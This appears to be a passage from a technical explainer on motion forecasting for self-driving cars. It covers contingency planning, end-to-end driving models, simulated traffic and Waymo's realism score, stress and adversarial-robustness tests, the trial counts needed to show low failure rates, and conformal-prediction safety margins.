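With the same forecasts, a planner that minimised ordinary expected cost collided in 12.8 per cent of simulations, and the contingency planner in 7.9 per cent. The published percentages all fit a total of 164 simulations, which would mean 21 collisions against 13. Chance could explain a gap of that size, but the result is more convincing because the contingency planner also travelled farther, averaging 63 metres instead of 56.

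The planner can prepare only for futures that the forecaster supplies. Cui, Casas and colleagues therefore trained their forecaster to produce 15 futures that call for different driving plans, rather than 15 that differ only in the road users' positions. Without this training objective, the collision rate rose to 11.0 per cent. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) also attributes most of its planner's safety gain to planning against several sampled futures at once.

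Contingency planning protects against overconfidence when a hard rule requires the plan to avoid a collision in every mode, whatever that mode's probability. Without the rule, the planner still chooses the lane change at p = 0.95, because its expected cost is 17.25, compared with 21 for gentle braking. In Zheng and colleagues' formulation, the probabilities affect only which safe plan has the lowest expected cost. Under the rule, the planner cannot choose the lane change even at p = 0.95, because it ends in a crash if the other car stops.

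The rule treats a mode with a 0.1 per cent probability as seriously as one with 50 per cent, which brings back the frozen-car problem, so engineers usually limit which modes it covers. It also gives no protection against a mode missing from the forecast. Zheng and colleagues give 0.95 as an example of a probability at which software might treat an agent's intention as settled, and warn that the safety of doing so depends on the forecast's calibration. With that cutoff, an overconfident forecast of 0.95 for another mode would remove "stops" from the plan altogether.

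The branching time, when the plan divides into separate branches for the forecast modes, is another source of error. *RACP* warns that if the modes are still ambiguous at that point, the car may follow the wrong branch into a collision. Branching later is safer but makes the shared opening of the plan more cautious, since it has to suit every mode for longer. The planner in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) adapts the branching time to the scene.

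Replanning reduces the effect of forecast errors, even in a planner without branches, as long as the next forecast is better than the last. It helps little when the forecaster repeats the same mistake at every update, and it can make the plan switch back and forth when the forecast is unstable.

### Driving models that output the car's own path as tokens

The methods above assume that the software produces a forecast that an engineer can inspect. Since 2025, many research groups have trained single networks that turn camera images into a path for the car, and several of these networks write the path as motion tokens. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) represents 6.4 seconds of driving as 64 tokens, one for each tenth of a second. *AutoVLA-D* writes the path first as tokens and then as coordinates, because the tokens were less accurate as a final answer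 but producing them first improved the coordinates.

These models differ in how much they reveal about other road users.

| Model | What an engineer can inspect about other road users while it drives |
|---|---|
| NativeDrive | Nothing separate; the network draws a labelled map of the scene only during training |
| *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* | Lists of numbers summarising the nearest agents, which need decoding |
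| *AutoVLA-D* | On one benchmark, a written account of the critical objects and the reasons for the path |
| DAP | A predicted map of the scene for each future step, produced before the car's own token |
| Waymo's foundation model | Predicted behaviour of other road users, beside the car's path |

The main argument for a single network is that every part of it can be trained to improve the final path. In a chain of separate modules, the forecaster learns to reduce its own error, even where that error doesn't affect the plan, and it passes on only a few paths and probabilities. A single network can pass on any information that helps planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a path is also much easier to check than raw steering and throttle commands, because software can test it for collisions, comfort and progress.

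NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super model outputs a written reasoning trace with each path. NVIDIA says the trace helps engineers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. This would restore part of what a separate forecast provides. But the same network generates both the trace and the path, and a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the path depended on it.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in networks that go straight from pixels to steering, because engineers cannot easily find out how the networks reach a decision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, says even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo competes with companies that sell this simpler design, so its opinion is not neutral. However,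 NVIDIA's own *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) also describes end-to-end models trained by imitation as brittle in rare, safety-critical situations.

Imitation training does not measure how dangerous a path is. Ye and colleagues compare two paths that drift equally far from the human driver's, one to the left and one to the right. Their training losses are nearly the same, but the right-hand path hits another vehicle. Ye and colleagues also found that imitation alone linked DAP's path only weakly to its own forecast of the scene, so a correct forecast in the log is weak evidence that the car used it. They added rewards for keeping clear of obstacles to strengthen the link.

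Comparing planned paths with a human driver's path cannot replace a forecast either. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports simulator results for VaVAM, an end-to-end driving model. VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in drives it completed (2.0 metres). Intersections were most frequent in the middle of the planned paths, reaching 8.2 per cent at 2.5 seconds ahead, compared with 1.2 per cent at the first point and 3.5 per cent at the last. Checking only where each path ends would therefore miss most of them. Adjusting the paths by a few centimetres raised VaVAM's closed-loop score by 16.5 points.

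Scores based on outcomes work better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) multiplied each model's scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. The product ranked eight models almost as closed-loop driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Eight models is a small sample, and such a score can identify a model that drives badly but not the cause.

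Where a model outputs no forecast, an engineer can try to extract one from its internal numbers. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for three driving models that receive vehicle positions instead of camera images. One learned by imitation, one by reinforcement learning, and the third was SMART, the token model described earlier. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, for each model to predict from its internal numbers which square of a grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies related methods to a model that drives from sensor data, on the grounds that a model's intermediate outputs reveal little about its inner workings.

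In the simulated collisions of the imitation and reinforcement learning models, the probe's signal for the nearby vehicle became strong only in the last second (ten steps) before impact. At 20 m/s, a car that begins braking one second before impact still hits at about 39 km/h. The models also drove worse when Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. They had apparently learned to use other traffic as a cue for where to go.

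To test whether the internal forecasts influence the plan, Jeon and colleagues altered them and checked for changes in the car's planned path, which they also read with a probe. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning model and 40 of 64 for SMART. This is good evidence that the models use their forecasts at least some of the time. The evidence that correcting a wrong forecast repairs the plan is weaker, since only 34 of the 181 cases tested this, and the researchers did not drive the altered plans.

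Probes are still too coarse to replace a forecast in an investigation like the driveway example. Each square of the grid is 12.5 metres wide, more than three traffic lanes, so a car that pulls out and a car that stops could end up in the same square.

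## Testing the forecaster in simulation and on the road before release

A forecaster that scores well on recorded driving can still cause a crash once a car acts on its forecasts. Engineers therefore run a series of tests before release, each closer to real driving than the one before. The early tests cost little and can cover millions of scenes. Later tests are slow and can put people at risk.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
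|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Whether a new version repeats a known mistake | How others would have reacted to a different plan |
| Simulation with reacting traffic | Crashes that happen because the car acts on its forecasts | Failures triggered by behaviour that the simulated traffic never produces |
| Staged scenes on a test track | Delays, braking and rare manoeuvres with the real car | Scenes that nobody thought of staging |
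| Silent running on the road | Forecast errors and calibration in today's traffic | What happens when the car acts on the forecasts |
| Supervised driving | How the whole car behaves in traffic | The rate of rare failures, because the mileage is too low |

### Replaying recorded drives

In a replay test, engineers run the new forecaster on recorded data and compare its output with what happened next. The test is fair as long as the forecaster runs alone, because its output cannot change the recording. If the company kept the raw sensor data, it can also rerun perception so that the forecaster receives tracks with realistic errors. Every incident on the hazard list can become a permanent replay test that each release has to pass.

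Replay becomes unreliable when the planner also runs and the simulated car leaves its recorded path. Suppose the new software brakes at 3 m/s² where the human driver kept a steady speed. After two seconds, the simulated car is 6 metres behind its recorded position. A recorded car following 10 metres behind does not react and hits the simulated car 2.6 seconds after braking starts. The crash counts against the software, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

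Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, call the gap between the car's simulated and recorded positions pose divergence. They note that replayed traffic looks far more aggressive than real drivers because it cannot react to the simulated car and give way. Rule-based traffic is too accommodating. An engineer can limit the problem by logging the gap and discarding the rest of the scene once it passes a set distance, which usually leaves only the first few seconds.

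### Simulation with traffic that reacts

Longer tests need simulated road users that respond to the car. Popular simulators mostly rely on replaying recorded traffic or on simple rules, according to Rahmani and colleagues, and the rules reproduce the overall flow of traffic better than the differences between individual drivers. Token models such as SMART are an alternative, because a model that can forecast a driver's next half second can also control a simulated car.

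A planner's test results depend on the choice of simulated traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners against several kinds of traffic in 1,000 difficult scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane keeping. In self-play, a policy learns by trial and error in traffic made up of copies of itself.

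| Planner | Rule-based traffic (IDM) | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Replayed traffic | Cautious self-play traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15 | 21 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| PDM-Closed | 24 | 29 | 30 | 21 | 8 |
| Self-play policy | 45 | 59 | 47 | 37 | 40 |
| SMART | 28 | 34 | 37 | 38 | 10 |
| PDM-Closed with self-play policy as backup | 57 | 74 | 63 | 52 | 39 |

The self-play policy did best in the traffic it had trained with, which the researchers regard as overfitting. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed beat the self-play policy 64 to 58 in rule-based traffic but lost to it 48 to 52 in cautious traffic. A supplier that reports a closed-loop score from only one kind of traffic therefore omits important information. The benchmark is also limited because its pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded paths and cannot react to the car.

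Engineers can also steer simulated road users towards the manoeuvre they want to test. *RLFTSim* trained a version of SMART to accept a goal for each agent, such as the far side of a U-turn. When the goals were the recorded agents' final positions, the share of agents that missed their goal fell from 16.6 to 9.2 per cent, and realism hardly changed (0.7830 before and 0.7819 after).

When testers steer simulated road users towards a chosen behaviour, they need to check that these agents don't meet the target through a shortcut. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a model with separate settings for safety, speed, acceleration and keeping to the road. When its developers asked an early version for slower driving, 76 per cent of the steered agents stalled. A test in that traffic would have looked calm only because most of the agents had stopped moving.

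### How the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

Before trusting simulated traffic, an engineer needs to know how closely it resembles real traffic, and the usual measure is the realism score from Waymo's Sim Agents challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and a map, and generate 32 different eight-second futures for everyone in the scene, up to 128 agents including the self-driving car. The model that moves the traffic has to be separate from the model that drives the car, so that a company could substitute each new release of its own driving software.

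Waymo has only one recorded future per scene, so it measures how probable the simulations make that recording. The calculation uses ten features in three groups:

- motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision
- map: leaving the road, distance to the road edge and running a red light

For each agent and feature, the scoring software sorts the simulated values into bins and calculates the share in each bin. It then looks up the share for the bin that the recorded value fell into at each time step. The feature's score is the geometric mean of these shares:

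feature score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Here p_t is the share for the recorded value at step t, and T is the number of steps. The realism score is a weighted average over all features and scenes. In the original version, collisions and leaving the road counted double.

Because the method pools the time steps, even a perfect simulator cannot reach 1. Suppose a recorded car stands still for four seconds and then passes evenly through eight other speed bins in the next four. A simulator that copied it exactly 32 times would have a share of 0.5 in the bin for standing still and 0.0625 in each of the others, so its speed score would be √(0.5 × 0.0625), or 0.18. Montali and colleagues found that copying the recordings scored 0.765 overall in the 2023 version.

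Second, the score barely reflects timing. A simulated car that drives for four seconds and then waits gets the same speed score as one that waits first, although the difference matters to a pedestrian at a crossing. Montali and colleagues pooled the steps so that a simulator would not have to reproduce each action at the exact recorded moment. That is reasonable for judging traffic, but wrong timing is one of the five kinds of forecast error, so a high realism score is weak evidence that a model forecasts well.

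The challenge also leaves out two hazards on the list. It represents road users as clean boxes with known types, so it does not reproduce the changing labels in Tempe. No one enters the scene after the simulation starts, so a cyclist cannot appear from behind a parked van.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. Scores have risen only slightly since 2025. The 15 best entries that year scored between 0.7776 and 0.7855, according to the TrajTok report by Zhang and colleagues. *Flow-ERD*, the flow-matching simulator described earlier, has since reached 0.7878.

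On the same scale, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* lists 0.3985 for traffic that keeps a constant velocity and 0.8330 for a copy of the recordings. The second figure comes from an older paper and perhaps an older version of the score, but if it is comparable, the leaders have closed almost 90 per cent of the gap between constant-velocity traffic and the recordings. Rule-based simulators can also score fairly well. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives 0.653 on the 2024 version of the score for SUMO, an open-source rule-based simulator.

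The gaps between the leading models' scores are now about as small as the uncertainty in those scores. In *RLFTSim*'s experiments, the standard error on the full validation set was about 0.0003, the same as the gap between first and second place in 2025. Comparing two models on the same scenes cancels some of that noise. *RLFTSim* also reports a different score for TrajTok (0.7861) than Zhang and colleagues do (0.7852), apparently because it gave every model full marks for obeying traffic lights so that it could include entries from earlier years. The paper acknowledges that a fault in the metric may partly explain why scores have levelled off.

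The realism score also does not measure safety, since it rewards simulated traffic for crashing as often as the recorded traffic does. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites a calculation in which human driving with all collisions and road departures removed scores 0.72, while driving that reproduces them scores 0.82. Many of those recorded collisions are probably labelling errors, such as two bounding boxes that overlap slightly in a car park. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a fine-tuned SMART model had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than a self-play policy trained with some human data, which scored 0.725.

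Some careless driving in simulated traffic is useful for testing. Montali and colleagues point out that real drivers are sometimes distracted, and that a bad planner should collide with simulated traffic. Several entrants in the 2023 challenge discarded futures that contained collisions. In a safety test, that filter could also remove crashes that the self-driving car caused.

A simulator that produces too many collisions creates a different problem. Wang, Xiang and colleagues measured collision rates of 5.5 per cent for SMART and 4.7 per cent after fine-tuning with CAT-K. At these rates, the simulator will cause many crashes in a large test, and engineers have to separate them from the crashes the car causes.

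An eight-second simulation is also short. In a longer one, road users enter and leave, and not every simulated agent has a recorded counterpart. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* therefore compares each stretch of simulated traffic with the most similar recorded scenes. This measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the standard score, versus 0.74 for the usual substitute, which compares the simulation with the entire validation set. In the paper's 31-second tests, models that never added agents seemed more realistic because emptier roads offer fewer chances to collide.

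### A blind spot that simulator and forecaster may share

Most entrants in the first challenge built their simulators from forecasting models, and SMART is now used as both a simulator and a forecaster. This suggests a danger, but what follows is an inference because none of the studies above measured it directly.

If a forecaster and the simulated traffic both use MotionLM's vocabulary and the same training data, simulation cannot reveal some of the forecaster's errors. On a straight road, that vocabulary can express braking of at most 6.75 m/s². The forecaster therefore cannot predict a car braking at 9 m/s², but no simulated car brakes that hard, so even ten million simulated trips will contain no crash of this kind. Simulation also misses manoeuvres that the vocabulary can express but the data lack, such as a driver starting a U-turn and giving up halfway. Both models assign such a manoeuvre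 almost no probability, so the forecaster is almost never tested on it.

The results of Distelzweig and colleagues make the inference more plausible, since their self-play policy looked best among drivers like itself. However, they tested planners, not forecasters, and the drivers shared habits because they had trained together, not because they shared a vocabulary or dataset.

Several checks can reveal the problem. The easiest is to count how often each item on the hazard list occurs in simulation and in recordings. If drivers brake harder than 7 m/s² once in 50,000 km of recorded driving and never in a million simulated kilometres, the simulator cannot test that hazard. A second check is to introduce a fault deliberately, for example by removing left turns from the forecaster's output or halving their probability, and then run the standard simulation suite. If the forecaster still passes,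 the suite would also miss a real fault of that size.

When the simulator and the forecaster share a motion vocabulary or training data, tests should add traffic from another source. Hand-written manoeuvres, reconstructed crashes and agents that search for a way to cause a collision produce behaviour that a model trained on ordinary driving does not. A simulator with continuous outputs removes the limits of a shared vocabulary, but the gaps in shared data remain. *RLFTSim* also warns that half-second tokens may make agents less responsive in fast-changing traffic. At 20 m/s, a simulated driver covers 10 metres before it can choose a new motion.

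### Stress tests

A stress test deliberately changes the forecaster's input and checks whether the forecast remains sensible. These tests follow the vocabulary checks described earlier. The first group covers unusual vehicles from the hazard list. Recordings of articulated buses and towed pickups are scarce, but an engineer can make more by editing ordinary recordings. For a bus, the software can hide the front section for two seconds while the rear section brakes. For a towed vehicle, it can keep a pickup's recorded path but rotate the body by 20 degrees.

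Unlike the software that labels benchmark data, a car's own tracker loses people behind vans and mixes up neighbours in a crowd. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *HiMAP* that most published trackers score below 72 per cent on IDF1, which measures how consistently a tracker keeps the same identity on the same object. They studied the extreme case, in which the forecaster receives past detections with no indication of which belong together. Their model stores where objects were on the map at each moment and uses a road user's present state to look up its likely past. Its final position errors were 11 per cent smaller than those of QCNet, a strong forecaster they retrained for the same conditions, and its miss rate was 4 per cent lower. They propose it as a fallback for when tracking fails.

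In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, da Silva Martins and colleagues (2026) give the forecaster an estimate of how uncertain each observation is, so it can rely less on the doubtful ones. Other methods instead try to clean the observation history before forecasting.

An engineer can test a forecaster by damaging clean recordings in known ways, such as removing half a second of data, splitting a track in two, swapping two identities, or changing a label from pedestrian to cyclist and back. The Tempe timeline is a ready-made case, with at least five label changes in about four seconds. The test should measure how often the damage moves the probability of "enters the car's path" across the braking threshold, in either direction, because an average error in metres would hide these crossings.

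**Slightly altered histories.** A small change in an agent's recent path should cause a small change in its forecast. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for the small changes that most increased forecast error. They moved each point of a vehicle's history by at most 1 metre, which would keep a car in its lane, and kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within the normal range of the data. Across three forecasters and three datasets, the altered histories raised forecast error by around 150 per cent. In 62.2 per cent of cases, the forecast moved by more than half a lane's width, enough to change it from staying in the lane to changing lanes.

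In the imagined attack, someone drives the crafted path near a self-driving car to make it brake on a motorway. The altered paths were recognisable because they kept switching between speeding up and slowing down. Smoothing the path histories and training the forecaster on randomly disturbed ones reduced its error under attack by 28 per cent.

Later studies found smaller effects under stricter limits on how a car can move, and better defences:

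| Study | What it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO* | Histories generated with a model of vehicle dynamics, so that a real car could drive them | Forecast error up by more than 50 per cent, and an error weighted by its effect on planning up by 37 per cent; some simulated cars left the road or crashed |
| Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* | Training that includes such histories, plus extra varied data | Accuracy on altered histories 46 per cent better, at a cost of 3 per cent on clean ones |

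These percentages are hard to apply to a current car. The forecasters date from 2022 or earlier, and the first study judged each of its forecasters on a single path, so a shift in the most likely path counted as a full error even if another predicted path was right. The search also looks for the worst change, which tracking noise will rarely produce, so it can show that a dangerous input exists close to an ordinary one but not how often a car will encounter it. The method is still useful for comparing two releases, because the one that needs a larger disturbance before its forecast flips is more robust.

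### Moving to a new city

A new city changes many inputs at once, including lane widths, junction layouts and how closely people follow each other. The modest rise in average error that Bouzidi and colleagues found on an unseen dataset is therefore weak evidence about the effect of any one of these changes.

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) shows one way to set up such a test. Its policies train on Waymo's recordings and then drive, with no further training, on nuPlan and Argoverse 2, two datasets from other companies. The policy controls only the tested car, while everyone else replays a recording. This isolates the policy from the other agents' behaviour, but the replayed traffic can't react to the car. The experiment repeats every training run with four random seeds to avoid mistaking a lucky run for an ability to generalise.

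A company can run a similar test with its own data by leaving one city out of training and then testing the forecaster there. The drop in accuracy is a rough estimate of the drop to expect in the next city, and breaking it down by manoeuvre shows which manoeuvres to collect data on first.

Even methods that avoid learning from local drivers need some local recordings for testing. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses Waymo's realism measure because it captures how human-like the driving is, whereas nuPlan's measures mostly check thresholds and rules. Waymo's measure compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic, so calculating it for a new place requires recordings of how people drive there.

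### On the track and on the road

**Staged track scenes** come next, for hazards too dangerous to wait for in traffic. The driveway crash in Las Vegas is a good candidate, since the fault appeared only above 40 mph. On a track, a remotely controlled soft target can edge out and stop while the car approaches with its real sensors, computing delays and brakes. Engineers can repeat the scene in the rain or with the target starting half a second later.

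Track tests always involve few runs, so they are poor for estimating failure rates. If 20 runs pass without a failure, the failure rate in that scene could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A dummy on a moving platform also lacks many of the cues a forecaster may use, such as a glance or a change of stride, so a failure may be caused by the dummy rather than the forecaster. Track tests are good for confirming that a fix works and that the simulator models the car's braking correctly.

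**Silent running**, often called shadow mode, tests the new forecaster in a car that a person or an older release is driving. The forecaster receives live data, and its output goes only to a log. After eight seconds, the software can score each forecast against the path the agent actually took, without human labelling, as long as the tracker has not lost the agent.

This is the best test of calibration. If each of 100 cars passes 300 driveways a day, the fleet collects 30,000 cases. Checking a forecast of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000, so a single day would be enough for driveways as a whole. Rarer groups, such as wheelchair users at unmarked crossings, could take months. Engineers can also log every scene where the old and new forecasters disagree strongly and study those first.

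A major limitation of silent running is that other road users respond to whoever is really driving, so the log never contains the scenes that the new forecaster would have led the car into. Tran and colleagues measured this dynamics gap. A forecaster could look excellent while a cautious human drives and then do worse in control, because a car that hesitates more makes the people around it behave differently.

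In **supervised driving**, the new software drives in real traffic with a trained person ready to take over. This tests the forecaster, planner and brakes together. But when the person takes over, engineers can't see what would have happened next, so they have to reconstruct it in a simulator, which has its own errors. Supervision also gives little protection if the person stops paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed. A company should begin supervised driving only when earlier tests have found nothing serious, and should not rely on it to find failures that happen once in a million turns.

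### How many trials a rare failure needs

Cruise's one crash in 123,560 unprotected left turns, described with the other hazards, is a rate of about 8 per million. Because the estimate is based on a single crash, its 95 per cent interval is very wide, from about 0.2 to 45 per million. A fleet making 100,000 such turns a month would have about one crash every four years at the low end and four or five a month at the high end.

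Showing that a failure rate is low takes many trials. If the rate is r, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/r. This gives the 3/n limit used earlier to check calibration. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per million, a tester therefore needs about 3 million trials with no failures, and more if some occur.

| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 per million |
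|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

At 20 unprotected left turns per car per day, 1,000 cars would need 150 days to make 3 million. The software must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 per million turns, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million without a failure. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, its true rate has to be about 0.07 per million, roughly a thirteenth of the target.

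The formula assumes independent trials, which is easy to forget in simulation. Three million runs that start from the same 1,000 recorded scenes still cover only 1,000 scenes. If a fault appears in one scene in 10,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of those scenes contains it. The two Waymo cars that hit the same pickup illustrate how repeated trials of one scene tend to give the same result. Each new release is different software, so the old count applies to it only as far as engineers can show that the change did not affect left turns.

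### Miles, injuries and robotaxi fleets

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

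Testers can instead count injuries, which are far more common than deaths. At the human rate of about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation requires only 3.9 million miles. But fewer injuries may not mean proportionally fewer deaths, because a car that rarely has minor collisions may still have a fault that appears only at high speed.

The other reply is to spend the trials where failures are likely. The overall rate can be split in two:

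failure rate = (how often the dangerous situation arises) × (how often the car fails in it)

Suppose an oncoming driver goes straight on from a turning lane in 1 of every 1,000 left turns, and the self-driving car fails only in those cases. To show that it fails in fewer than 1 in a million left turns overall, the tester has to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases, which takes 3,000 varied trials instead of 3 million. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments, then corrected for the artificially high frequency of those moves. They reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

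Both factors can be wrong. The first has to come from recorded driving, and a tenfold error in it changes the answer tenfold. The second comes mostly from simulation, where the shared blind spot applies in full. If the simulated drivers cannot produce the manoeuvre that the forecaster fails on, faster testing will not correct the error. The sum also omits failures in situations that nobody listed.

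Robotaxi fleets now drive enough for their crash rates to be compared directly with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's driverless crash rates up to January 2025 with human rates for the same kinds of road in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95 per cent interval, 87 to 99 per cent). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and significantly fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The researchers work for Waymo, but the crash reports come from a federal database that others can check. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by 2026, so a comparison over its whole record would be more precise, although it would still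 include few fatal crashes.

This is strong evidence about the whole car but weak evidence about the forecaster. A robotaxi has no drunk or texting driver, does not speed, and monitors every direction at once, which would reduce junction crashes even with a mediocre forecaster. A cautious planner can also prevent crashes despite bad forecasts by leaving more room. The total combines many software releases, so it could remain good for months after one of them introduced a fault like the one above 40 mph in Las Vegas.

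A company can better estimate the forecaster's share from its fleet's logs. Engineers can apply the planner rerun described earlier to every crash, near miss and hard stop, then count, for each release, the events per million miles in which the plan improves. Outsiders cannot calculate this because crash reports don't include the forecasts.

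## Limiting the harm of wrong forecasts while the car is driving

Even a well-tested forecaster will sometimes be wrong about a road user's path, and several methods limit the harm. Conformal prediction uses past errors to add a margin to each forecast. Reachable sets cover everywhere a road user could go. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets distances for the car to keep regardless of the forecast. Monitors detect signs that a forecast is wrong and switch the car to a simpler fallback.

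### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a forecaster's past errors into a region around each new forecast:

1. Run the finished forecaster on recorded scenes that it did not train on, and take one agent from each scene.
2. Measure each error, for example the distance between the forecast position and the true position two seconds ahead.
3. Choose an acceptable share of misses, δ, and sort the n errors from smallest to largest. The radius is the error at rank (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.
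4. On the road, draw a circle of that radius around each new forecast and keep the car out of it.

With 999 errors and δ = 5 per cent, the rank is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the radius is the 950th smallest error, say 1.3 metres. A new pedestrian's error brings the total to 1,000. If her scene is like the recorded ones, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 950 smallest, and therefore no more than 1.3 metres.

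This argument works for any forecaster, but a poor one needs a large radius. At the T-junction in the opening section, a forecaster that always predicts a left turn is 40 metres off half the time, so its radius is 40 metres and its circle covers both roads. A forecaster that outputs both turns can have a much smaller radius, because the engineer measures each error from the nearest forecast path and draws a circle around every path.

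The 1.3-metre circle covers one moment, but a forecast like MotionLM's has 16 time steps. The simplest way to cover them together is to divide the 5 per cent equally among them, which leaves 0.31 per cent for each step and so requires about 99.7 per cent coverage. With 999 errors, the radius at each step is the 997th smallest error, or the third largest. With fewer than 319 errors, the method gives no finite radius because the required rank is higher than the number of errors.

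This correction is more conservative than necessary because a forecast that is wrong at one step is usually wrong at the next. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) instead gives each recorded path a single score, its largest scaled error at any step. With 999 recorded paths, the 950th smallest score serves as a bound for all the steps together, and 19 paths are enough to get a finite radius.

### What the guarantee covers

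The guarantee requires the recorded scenes and the new scene to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new agent then stays inside its region with a probability of at least 95 per cent, averaged over new scenes and over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. For a single calibration set, a formula used in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) implies that, with 999 errors, the engineer can be 99 per cent confident that the true coverage is at least about 93 per cent.

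A prediction region can meet its average coverage guarantee and still miss every case in a dangerous subgroup. Suppose 4 per cent of pedestrians at the kerb step out. If the region contains the paths of 99 per cent of those who stay and none of those who step out, its coverage is 0.96 × 0.99, or 95 per cent. This meets a 95 per cent guarantee but does not protect the people the car could hit.

Calibrating each group separately helps only if the software can identify the group in advance. It can use a separate radius for pedestrians near a bus stop, but not for pedestrians who are about to step into the road, because it cannot yet identify them.

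The guarantee also applies only to the agents and times in the calculation, so a pedestrian whom the perception system misses has no region. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes that the guarantee neither ensures that the robot has a feasible response nor covers the moments between time steps. At 20 m/s, a car moves 10 metres between half-second steps, so the planner needs an extra margin to cover that gap.

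### Planning around the regions

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds conformal prediction regions into a planner. At every future step, the planned path must stay at least a set safety distance plus that step's conformal radius away from each forecast position. The planner carries out the first step, then replans with new forecasts.

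In their first test, a simulated robot moved among three pedestrians. With 2,000 calibration runs, 20 time steps and a 95 per cent target, the regions contained the pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test runs, although 475 would have met the target. The regions were larger than necessary, as expected when the 5 per cent error allowance is divided among the steps.

Their second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car crossing an intersection among four pedestrians. The car came too close in 1 of 100 runs, below the target limit of 5. However, Lindemann and colleagues made two changes that the theorem does not cover. First, they corrected for only 30 of the 60 steps in each run, because they had few calibration runs. Correcting for all 60 would have made the radius equal to the largest of the 1,500 errors. Second, they let the planner break the distance rule with a penalty, because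 it could not always find a path that kept the required distance. The theorem assumes that such a path always exists.

A planner favors the candidate path that looks clearest, so it tends to pick paths for which the forecast is too optimistic. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) therefore calibrates the whole procedure, including the choice of path. Its score is how much the software overestimated the gap between the car and other road users on the chosen path.

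One study used 300 nuPlan drives, half for calibration and half for testing. When the software judged each path against a single forecast future, it had to subtract 1.43 metres from the predicted gap to reach 90 per cent coverage. After the subtraction, 68.7 per cent of the chosen paths still had a gap of zero or more. When the software took account of the forecast's spread by using the average gap over the worst 10 per cent of sampled futures, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the share rose to 87.3 per cent, with coverage still above the target.

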